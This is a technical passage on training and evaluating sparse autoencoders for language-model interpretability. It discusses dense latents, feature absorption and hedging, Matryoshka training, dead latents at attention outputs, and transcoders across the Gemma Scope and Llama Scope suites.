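A latent's frequency is the fraction of inputs in a batch on which it fires. Like L0, it depends only on which latents are on, so the substitute gradient that lets an L0 penalty train the thresholds also works for a penalty on the frequency of individual latents. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025) describes a frequency penalty that replaces the L0 penalty. Gemma Scope 2 instead keeps the quadratic L0 penalty and adds a second term that penalizes frequent latents.

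McDougall and colleagues don't print a formula for the second term. A simple penalty with the same purpose, where $p_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$ in the batch, would be

$$\mu \sum_i \max(0,\; p_i - 0.1)^2.$$

This term adds no penalty for a latent that fires on 5% of tokens. For one that fires on 30%, it adds $0.4\mu$ to the penalty on each activation, which raises the threshold until the latent fires less.

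McDougall and colleagues used what they call an aggressive version of the penalty, which eliminated every latent with a firing frequency above 10%, as measured on 50,000 sequences. They justify this partly by interpretability. In a test on Gemma 3 1B, a model wrote an explanation for each latent and then tried to pick out the sequences on which the latent fired, and it did slightly worse for frequent latents. They publish no comparison between SAEs with and without the penalty, so its effect on reconstruction is unknown.

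If the language model uses some direction on most tokens, an SAE trained with this penalty can raise the latent's threshold so that it fires only on the strongest 10% of tokens, leaving the direction's contribution on other tokens in the error. It can also split the direction among several latents that each fire on a different tenth of the text. Splitting doesn't raise L0, since only one of these latents fires at a time, and each may look more specific than the original. A reader of the note on the frequency penalty suggested that the frequent latents could be basis directions for a subspace that the model uses densely, and that splitting them could improve interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's features. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, since the penalty didn't follow from any definition of a good decomposition.

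### Evidence that dense latents are real

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, though it should have had them if training produced them whatever the data. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. The result was the same with 16K and 32K latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

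Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens also come in pairs whose encoder directions are nearly opposite, as are their decoder directions. Latent values can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. The same constraint should apply to *Llama Scope*, whose latents are also non-negative. Sun and colleagues found these pairs in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

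They then examined the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B layer by layer and managed to explain some of the dense latents:

- Some track position, meaning how far the token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. A model needs this all the time, for example to predict a full stop.
- In the early layers, some fire on words that carry meaning (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and not on function words.
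- In the last layer, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. They make up 20% of the dense latents there, which implies about 100 dense latents in total and at least ten active on an average token.
- Also in the last layer, about 40% of dense latents lie largely in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these lowered the entropy of the output, so the model seems to use them to regulate its confidence.
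- In the middle layers, some seem to keep track of the current topic. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues steered the model along each pair of topic latents and asked a language model which of the two topics the continuation fitted. The language model found only 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it judged them against examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% unclear when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents mean different things in different contexts, though they can't rule out a single abstract meaning that nobody has recognised.

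This also shows why interpretability scores can't settle the dispute. A latent that regulates confidence, or that represents the current topic, whatever it is, would be hard to explain from a list of texts on which it fires, so it would get a low score even if the model depended on it.

The experiments provide stronger evidence about the subspace that dense latents span than about the individual latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* explains fewer than half of the dense latents it finds, and suggests that some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. It adds that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, supports this reading. It found that training from a different random seed changes the frequent latents but not the subspace they span,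 so the individual latents are partly arbitrary.

Both sides may be partly right. The frequency penalty can't remove a dense signal from the model, but a single dense latent probably never identified that signal reliably. Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the note that introduced the penalty and the paper by Sun and colleagues that criticises such penalties as ad hoc. Sun and colleagues would prefer SAEs that set aside some capacity for dense subspaces and use sparse latents only for the rest. For now, a researcher interested in position or confidence is probably better off with the original Gemma Scope, which still has the dense latents. Someone who wants latents with narrow, readable meanings has a reason to prefer Gemma Scope 2, though a signal present on most tokens may have ended up in several latents or in the reconstruction error.

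## Width and what extra latents learn

At the same L0, a wider SAE has room for much rarer concepts, but the extra latents may instead split concepts that the narrow SAE already had or represent common combinations of them.

### The width sweeps

In addition to the two widths used on every layer, Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders of increasing width on the residual stream at one middle layer of each model.

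| Width | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2^{14}$ (16K) | every layer, all positions | every layer, all positions | 4 billion |
| $2^{15}$ (32K) | layer 12 | layer 20 | 8 billion |
| $2^{16}$ (65K) | every layer, all positions | layer 20 | 8 billion |
| $2^{17}$ (131K) | layer 12 | every layer, all positions | 8 billion |
| $2^{18}$ (262K) | layer 12 | layer 20 | 8 billion |
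| $2^{19}$ (524K) | layer 12 | layer 20 | 8 billion |
| $2^{20}$ (1M) | layers 5, 12, 19 | layers 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion |

Gemma Scope's width series runs from $2^{14}$ to $2^{19}$ latents. The team used the same values of $\lambda$ at every width, so the penalty for an active latent stays the same, and researchers can attribute most of the difference between widths to width itself. Comparisons with the narrowest SAEs are slightly less reliable because the team trained those on half as many tokens as the others. The series excludes the million-latent SAEs because the team trained them with a different range of $\lambda$.

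Gemma Scope's series of SAE widths on Gemma 2 9B ranges from 4.6 to 146 times the activation dimension, compared with 8 and 32 times for Llama Scope's 32K and 128K SAEs.

Both teams found that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0, and that most latents fire less often as the width grows. The first result is expected because a wide SAE could include every latent of a narrow one and leave the rest off, so its best possible loss can't be higher. The second is expected because spreading the same L0 over more latents makes each fire less often on average. These results are a check that training still works at large widths, but they would look much the same whatever the extra latents had learned.

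### Splitting and combinations

Feature splitting occurs when a single latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case while looking for Gemma Scope latents that detect the first letter of a word. One 16K SAE at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

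They found such splits automatically by training a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires.) In a typical split, the second latent adds about 0.08 to F1 and each later one adds less than 0.01. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

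This kind of splitting does little harm, because both halves are easy to find and to understand. A researcher may even prefer them separate.

Latents for combinations of features are more of a concern. Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent for French text and one for legal text. Both fire on a French contract, which adds $2\lambda$ to Gemma Scope's loss. A wider SAE can add a latent for "French legal text" and switch the other two off, which adds only $\lambda$. The reconstruction is just as good, but the SAE has learned nothing new about the language model.

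A rough calculation shows when the loss favours this. The combined latent saves $\lambda$ every time the combination occurs. A latent for a new feature of strength $a$, which the narrow SAE misses entirely, removes an error of $a^2$ and costs $\lambda$. If the combination occurs on a fraction $p_{\text{comb}}$ of tokens and the new feature on a fraction $p_{\text{new}}$, the combination is the better use of a latent when

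$$p_{\text{comb}}\,\lambda > p_{\text{new}}\,(a^2 - \lambda).$$

With $\lambda = 6 \times 10^{-4}$ and $a = 0.1$ in normalised units, the new feature is worth about 16 times as much per occurrence, so the combination has to be more than 16 times as common. With $a = 0.03$ the new feature is worth only half as much as the combination. Weak and rare features therefore lose out first. A wide SAE has already covered the strong and common ones, so one would expect combinations to take a growing share of the latents as the width increases. (All this assumes perpendicular features and an encoder that detects the combination cleanly.)

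Lieberum and colleagues think the sparsity penalty could plausibly have this effect, but they leave open whether it would make wide SAEs more or less useful. They released SAEs of several widths partly so that others could study the question.

### One Brexit latent

*Llama Scope* gives a counterexample to the idea that wide SAEs learn only frequent combinations of old features. The team chose a latent in the narrow SAE at layer 15 that fires on historical events harmful to humanity, then collected the latents with the most similar decoder directions, six from each of two narrow SAEs (one TopK, one ReLU) and 24 from the 128K SAE. All of them concern wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. One latent in the wide SAE fires only on Brexit, while the most similar latent in the narrow SAEs is a general one for historical movements. The team concludes that wide SAEs can also learn entirely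 new features.

This is one case from one hand-picked neighbourhood, and it's weak evidence even as a single case. Ordinary splitting would also produce a Brexit latent whose closest relative is "historical movements". The latent could also be a combination, since latents for Britain, the European Union and referendums might add up to most of the Brexit direction even if none of them is close to it or to the cluster that the team examined.

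The team writes that the wide latents are not merely linear combinations of the narrow ones. But the 32,768 narrow directions almost certainly span the whole 4,096-dimensional space, which would make every direction a linear combination of them. The informative test is whether a *few* narrow latents add up to the Brexit direction, and a list of nearest neighbours can't show that. The example shows that the wide SAE has a more specific latent than the narrow one, but not whether the feature is new.

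### Absorption

In splitting, specific latents replace a general one and together cover the same cases. In absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing in some cases that a specific latent now covers.

Latent 6510 in the 16K SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B (with an L0 of 59) looks like a detector for words that start with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81 and fires on most such words, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds only to variants of "short", fires on that word instead.

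Chanin and colleagues checked that latent 1085 represents "starts with S" on the word "short" in place of latent 6510. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the raw activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. They then prompted the model to name the word's first letter and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

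Someone who looked up latent 6510 would see a list of words starting with S and reasonably conclude that it detects them. The list contains only tokens on which the latent fires, so it omits the words starting with S on which it doesn't.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss rewards this. Take a parent feature $\mathbf{f}_1$ ("starts with S") and a child feature $\mathbf{f}_2$ ("short") that never occurs without its parent. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. Give the two latents these encoder and decoder directions, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

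$$\mathbf{e}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{f}_2, \quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1, \qquad \mathbf{e}_2 = \mathbf{f}_2, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1.$$

On a token with only the parent, latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 is off. On a token with both, latent 1 has the value $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 has the value 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2.$$

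The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If the features occur together on a fraction $p_{11}$ of tokens and the parent occurs alone on a fraction $p_{10}$, the expected L1 norm is $p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$. This falls as $\delta$ rises, so full absorption has the lowest loss.

The proof uses the older L1 penalty. With Gemma Scope's L0 penalty, partial absorption doesn't lower the penalty, because latent 1 still counts as active. The penalty falls by $\lambda$ all at once when $1 - \delta$ drops below the latent's threshold. TopK has no penalty, but absorption frees one of the K places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found a clear absorption pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on synthetic data with a parent and a child feature.

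Absorption requires a separate latent for the child, such as one for "short", so one would expect more absorption in wider SAEs. Chanin and colleagues measured this on Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for the 2B model, at widths of 16K and 65K latents. For each letter, they took the tokens that the probe classified correctly but the first-letter latents missed. They counted those on which a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe's direction, dominated the model's answer. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and there was more of it in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0.

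The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it leaves out cases where two latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of 26, because after that the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer.

They also tested whether they could change the letter the model names by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked better with 16K SAEs than with 65K ones, even though the 65K SAEs had better reconstruction. It worked best at an L0 between 75 and 150.

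There is less evidence of absorption in Llama SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found it in ReLU and TopK SAEs that they trained on the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model than the one Llama Scope covers. Nothing in Llama Scope's training would prevent absorption, and an L0 of 50 is in the range where Gemma Scope's SAEs have it.

### Hedging

Absorption increases with width, but narrowing an SAE creates a different problem, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, its latents mix in parts of the features that have no latent of their own.

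Take the same parent and child, but with only one latent for both. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 20% of tokens and with the child on 5%. A latent that points exactly along the parent reconstructs the first group perfectly and misses the child on the second, for an average squared error of 0.05. If the latent tilts towards the child by an angle $\varphi$, the error becomes

$$0.2\,\sin^2\varphi + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi),$$

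which is lowest at about 13°, where it equals 0.038. At that angle the child's share of the latent is 0.24 times the parent's. *Feature Hedging* includes a training run with these frequencies, in which the trained latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, so the calculation matches well. The mechanism is the one by which too low an L0 corrupts latents, except that here the SAE lacks latents altogether, not just permission to use them.

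A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the child never occurs without the parent and mixing the child in doesn't make the latent fire more often. When two features tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative component of the missing one, and the penalty doesn't prevent that either. A strong penalty does help if the features are only weakly correlated and the second sometimes occurs alone, because then the mixed latent fires on extra tokens.

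| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | a general latent has exceptions | a latent contains part of another feature |
| Cause | the pressure for sparsity | the reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | one implies the other, at least mostly | any correlation |
| Latents for the two features | both have one | only one has one |
| Worse in | wider SAEs | narrower SAEs |

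To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE, then continued training two copies, one with 64 new latents and one without. If the old latents had contained pieces of the features that the new ones picked up, the old decoder directions should lose those pieces. To compute the hedging degree, they projected the change in each old decoder direction onto the space spanned by the new latents and averaged the lengths of the projections. They then subtracted the same average for 64 random directions, because even a random change in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B has about a sixth of its length in a random 64-dimensional subspace.

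The experiments covered SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a check on Llama 3.2 1B. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it fell a lot as width increased but never reached zero. L0 had a much smaller effect, apart from some extra hedging in BatchTopK SAEs at very low L0.

These SAEs were not Gemma Scope's, and each was trained on only 500 million tokens. The narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope have 16K and 32K latents, well above the range with the worst hedging, so hedging may do only modest damage in practice. But no width eliminates both problems, and the widest SAE tested had an eighth as many latents as Gemma Scope's widest.

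### No width gives a unique set of units

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find all of a model's basic features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests whether SAEs find all the features and whether the features they find are basic.

SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by moving latents into it from a larger one. Some of these latents improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added, which means that it was incomplete and they contain information it lacked. Leask et al. call these novel latents. Others, called reconstruction latents, duplicate what the smaller SAE already does and can replace the latents there that behave similarly. Stitching would also be a better test of the Brexit latent than looking at its nearest neighbours, because it would show whether adding the latent to the 32K SAE improves reconstruction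 on text about Brexit.

The other test uses a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The directions of a large SAE's latents often break down into a few shared parts that resemble latents from a smaller SAE, which suggests that many of the large SAE's latents aren't basic units. *A is for Absorption* cites an earlier example in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

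Absorption would produce the last of these parts. Under full absorption, the decoder direction for "short" is the sum of the directions for "short" and "starts with S", so a meta-SAE would find two parts in it. Some composite latents in large SAEs may therefore be ordinary specific features that have absorbed their parent features, while others may be combinations like "French legal text", which need a different remedy.

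A wider SAE finds features that a narrower one misses, but it also combines features that the narrower one kept separate. Leask et al. advise either looking for basic units with another method or accepting that there may be none and choosing the width that suits the task. Gemma Scope's range of widths makes the second option practical, at least at two layers.

### Different seeds give different dictionaries

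Even with the recipe and width fixed, the directions an SAE learns depend on its random initial weights. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reviews earlier findings that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds often learn qualitatively different sets of directions. The unstable dense latents discussed earlier are one example.

Their measure is the average cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction in one SAE and the most similar decoder direction in the other. A value of 1 would mean that the two SAEs agree completely.

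Brzozowski and Chung attribute part of the instability to the freedom that standard training leaves between encoder and decoder. If an activation consists of one latent's decoder direction, $\mathbf{x} = a\,\mathbf{d}_i$, then, ignoring biases, the encoder computes $a\,(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$, so the reconstruction is right only if $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i = 1$. In trained SAEs of every modern type, they found that this product clusters near 1 for many latents and near 0 for a substantial fraction. The latents near 0 tended to be harder to explain and less likely to reappear in another SAE.

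Their fix builds the constraint into the encoder. Training updates a free vector $\mathbf{a}_i$, and the encoder direction is

$$\mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{a}_i + \frac{1 - \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

which makes $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ exactly 1 at every step. Gemma Scope's SAEs start with this property, because their encoder begins as the transpose of a decoder with unit-length columns, but nothing holds them to it afterwards.

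Brzozowski and Chung tested this constraint on Pythia 160M and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction improved, dead latents fell to nearly zero, and SAEs from different seeds agreed more. The seed comparison included TopK SAEs with 65K latents and K = 20 on the Gemma model. Most of these runs used 50 million tokens, while Gemma Scope's shortest runs used 4 billion. Longer training might also make SAEs agree more, so it's unclear how much the constraint would help a suite like Gemma Scope.

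The constraint also does not prevent absorption. In the parent-and-child example above, both $\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2 \cdot \mathbf{d}_2$ equal 1 for every value of $\delta$.

Llama Scope's users can't check a latent against a second training run, but Gemma Scope's other sparsity levels provide a rough substitute. A latent is less likely to be an accident of one training run if it has a close match in the SAE at the next sparsity level or width.

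### Matryoshka training

In 2025 Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda proposed a way to get the general latents of a narrow SAE and the specific latents of a wide one in the same dictionary. They called it a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. Training fixes a list of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$ and requires the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width:

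$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big( \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S_m \Big).$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on them, such as the number that are active. TopK and BatchTopK versions drop the penalty. Latents early in the order contribute to every reconstruction, which pushes them to learn common, general concepts.

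To see the effect on absorption, take the parent and child again, with two latents and an inner level that contains only latent 1, the parent's. On a token with both features the losses are:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner level: squared error | 1 | 2 |
| Inner level: active latents | 1 | 0 |
| Full SAE: squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Full SAE: active latents | 2 | 1 |
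| Total loss | $1 + 3\lambda$ | $2 + \lambda$ |

An ordinary SAE has only the two "full SAE" rows, so absorption gives the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. With the inner level, absorption gives the higher loss as long as $\lambda$ is below ½, because the inner level has nothing else to reconstruct the parent with when the parent's latent is off. For features of strength $a$, the limit is $a^2/2$. For $a = 0.1$ in Gemma Scope's units, that is 0.005, about eight times the $\lambda$ used in the earlier examples.

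The method makes reconstruction worse. Avoiding absorption takes two active latents where absorption takes one, so at a fixed L0 the full SAE has one fewer for everything else. The full SAE is also trained on a loss in which its reconstruction error is only one of several terms, so it can't be expected to reconstruct as well as an SAE of the same width and L0 trained on that error alone.

Matryoshka training also brings back hedging, because the inner levels are narrow SAEs. In the one-latent example, the best tilt towards the child was about 13°. Adding the full SAE's loss with equal weight reduces the tilt to about 7°, if the child's latent can correct the remaining error on tokens with both features. *Feature Hedging* therefore describes Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for hedging.

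Absorption puts a negative component of the child into the parent's encoder, and hedging puts in a positive one, which suggests balancing the two errors. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each level its own weight $\beta_m$. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the two components roughly cancel, and the SAE learned the features almost perfectly.

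They then trained BatchTopK versions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with K = 40, levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and ten seeds for each setting. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. SAEs trained with a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, did better than a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and one of two SAEBench tests that remove a concept by switching off its latents. Scores on the other test were better with larger weights on the inner levels, and they couldn't explain the difference. They don't expect a single weight per level to cancel both errors for every latent, because the right balance depends on how often each child occurs with its parent.

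Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of the Matryoshka loss in all its SAEs, with the stated aim of reducing absorption. It also uses the penalty on frequent latents and the quadratic L0 penalty, so comparing the two Gemma suites can't isolate the effect of the Matryoshka loss. McDougall and colleagues recommend 16K transcoders for circuit analysis because the compute needed for wide ones grows quickly on the larger models.

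If Matryoshka training works as intended there, low-numbered latents should be more general than high-numbered ones, so a researcher looking for a broad concept could start with them. But they are also the most likely to contain pieces of other features, especially if the smallest level has fewer than 4,096 latents, the width below which hedging became severe.

Matryoshka SAEs still show some absorption. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce it further by changing the training text. They replaced 30% of the tokens at random with "..." before running the language model, to break up the co-occurrences that make absorption pay. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs scored as follows on an absorption test where 100 is best:

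| L0 | Matryoshka | Matryoshka with masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

On Gemma, masking helped at L0 values of 20 and 40 but not at 80 or 160, where there was little absorption left to remove. On Pythia 160M, it helped at all four L0 values, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. Explained variance changed by about a point or less on both models. Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent, which is too strong for the Gemma results.

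These SAEs have only 4,096 latents. At that width hedging is severe, but absorption is mildest because there are few specific latents to fire in place of general ones. No one has tested whether masking would help at 256K latents, a width used in Gemma Scope 2.

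## Which activations were used: sites, layers and chat models

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both read the residual stream after the MLP, but they read the attention output at different points. Both use activations mainly from base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as chat assistants.

### Where each suite reads

In a Gemma 2 layer, several attention heads run in parallel, and each produces an output vector. A learned matrix $\mathbf{W}_O$ combines these into one vector the size of the residual stream. The layer then applies RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its root mean square, and adds the result to the residual stream. It also applies an RMSNorm to the MLP output before adding it.

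Gemma Scope takes the attention head outputs before the output matrix $\mathbf{W}_O$ and the RMSNorm, concatenates them, and trains one SAE on the resulting vector. It takes the MLP output after its RMSNorm, so the SAE is trained on exactly what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Llama Scope takes the attention output after $\mathbf{W}_O$.

In Gemma Scope, each decoder direction of an attention SAE has a separate segment for each head, so a researcher can see which heads a latent comes from. To see what the latent writes to the residual stream, the researcher has to pass the direction through $\mathbf{W}_O$ and the normalisation. In Llama Scope, the direction is already in the residual stream's coordinates, but the heads' contributions are mixed together.

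Training on every layer also involves some repetition. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier evidence that SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. The paper concludes that anyone covering several layers should train on the MLPs rather than the residual stream.

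### Why the sites are hard to compare

Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs have a higher delta loss than its attention and MLP SAEs at a similar FVU. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because a residual-stream SAE replaces everything that later layers read, while the others replace one attention or MLP output, which is usually a small part of the residual stream.

A residual stream SAE can have a much higher delta loss than an MLP SAE even when both reconstruct their own activations equally well. Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 1, one MLP output has a variance of 0.04, and the SAE at each site has an FVU of 0.2. The residual SAE then adds an error with a variance of 0.2 to the residual stream, 25 times the 0.008 added by the MLP SAE. Even replacing the MLP output with its mean would add an error of only 0.04. A fairer comparison would divide each delta loss by the increase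 in loss from replacing that site's activation with its mean.

McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope*, however, reports that its residual SAEs generally do better than those at other sites on L0, explained variance and delta loss. The L0 and explained variance results are easy to reconcile with Gemma Scope, since Llama Scope sets K to 50 everywhere and its uncentred explained variance favours sites with a large mean activation.

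The results on delta loss do conflict. By the arithmetic above, Llama Scope's attention and MLP SAEs would have to be much worse than its residual ones to have a higher delta loss. The team conjectures that the cause is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers build up one feature together. If ten layers each contribute a tenth of a feature, the residual stream contains the whole feature, but an SAE on one layer's output receives only a fragment, which it may treat as noise. This requires some features to be more spread out than others, because if all were spread out equally, scaling the inputs would undo the effect. It also doesn't explain why Gemma Scope's FVU is similar across sites. The many dead latents in the attention SAEs may be part of the answer.

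### Dead latents at attention outputs

The Llama Scope team wrote in 2024 that dead latents were rarely an issue in its SAEs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), including five members of that team, evaluated the released SAEs in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* and found that the number of dead latents closely follows the number of dimensions the activations actually use.

Their measure is the effective rank. Take the singular values $\sigma_k$ of a large matrix of mean-centred activations, which say how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and compute

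$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give about 3.4.

Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 39% of the attention output's dimensions recovers over 99% of the loss that removing the whole output would cause. The same recovery takes 95% of the dimensions for the MLP output and 97% for the residual stream. In Llama Scope, the sites with low effective rank and many dead latents are the attention outputs at every layer and the MLP outputs at the last two layers.

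The proposed remedy changes only the starting weights. It finds the directions along which the activations vary most, projects the random decoder columns onto them, and sets the encoder to the transpose of the projected decoder. With 32K latents, this almost eliminated dead latents and reconstructed slightly better than the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues had used for TopK, without comparable extra computation. With a million latents, many still died, more than with the auxiliary loss, although the reconstruction was better.

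Using a different optimiser, SparseAdam, solved this. Adam with momentum keeps moving a latent's weights for a while after the latent stops firing, while SparseAdam updates only weights that have a gradient. Together, the two changes cut dead latents from 87% to under 1% at a million latents. Gemma Scope trained with Adam's momentum switched off, so its latents' weights also stay fixed when they have no gradient.

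It is not entirely clear why low-rank activations should lead to dead latents. Suppose the activations exactly filled a subspace with 60% of the 4,096 dimensions. A random direction would have 60% of its squared length in that subspace, give or take about one percentage point, so every latent would start out about equally misaligned. The difference between latents that die and latents that stay active must therefore arise during training. Wang and colleagues do not settle the cause, but mention optimisation dynamics and competition between latents as possible causes.

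*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a competing explanation for dead latents. Identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The paper attributes the difference to outliers in the activations and a mean far from zero. If the mean is large, a latent pointing away from it has a negative pre-activation on every input and is dead before training starts. Llama Scope's encoder doesn't subtract a bias from its input, and all its biases start at zero, so the mean isn't removed at the start of training. Effective rank doesn't reflect this problem because Wang and colleagues centre the activations before computing it. Both mechanisms could contribute.

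Gemma Scope may have avoided some of this trouble by training its attention SAEs on the head outputs before the output matrix is applied. Wang and colleagues found that this matrix compresses the head outputs into fewer dimensions. Nobody seems to have compared SAEs trained before and after the matrix on the same model.

### Transcoders

An SAE on an MLP's output describes what the MLP wrote but not how it got there from its input. A transcoder, which predicts the output from the input, can stand in for the MLP. Each latent's encoder direction $\mathbf{e}$ shows what it reads from the residual stream, and its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ shows what it writes. If one holds the attention patterns and the normalisation scales fixed, the direct effect of latent $i$ on the pre-activation of latent $j$ in a later layer is

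$$f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j).$$

The second factor is the same for every text, so part of a circuit can be read from the weights.

Lieberum and colleagues set up their Gemma 2 2B transcoders differently from their MLP SAEs, because a transcoder's input and output are in different spaces. They didn't initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder or subtract the decoder bias from the encoder's input.

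At the same L0, the transcoders increased the language model's loss more than the MLP SAEs did. In 2024 Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had found the reverse on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues give four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer architectures. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, in which one set of values multiplies another, and GPT-2 doesn't.
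- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- There may be a mistake in Gemma Scope's transcoders or in the SAEs of the GPT-2 study.
- Other training details may have improved SAEs more. The GPT-2 study used a low learning rate and did nothing to prevent dead latents.

Paulo and colleagues provide some evidence on which of these is right, though they didn't set out to. They trained MLP SAEs, transcoders and a new variant, the skip transcoder, on 8 billion tokens each. The table shows the percentage increase in the language model's loss when each replaces the MLP output.

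| Model | Width | K | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 32K | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 32K | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65K | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131K | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131K | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

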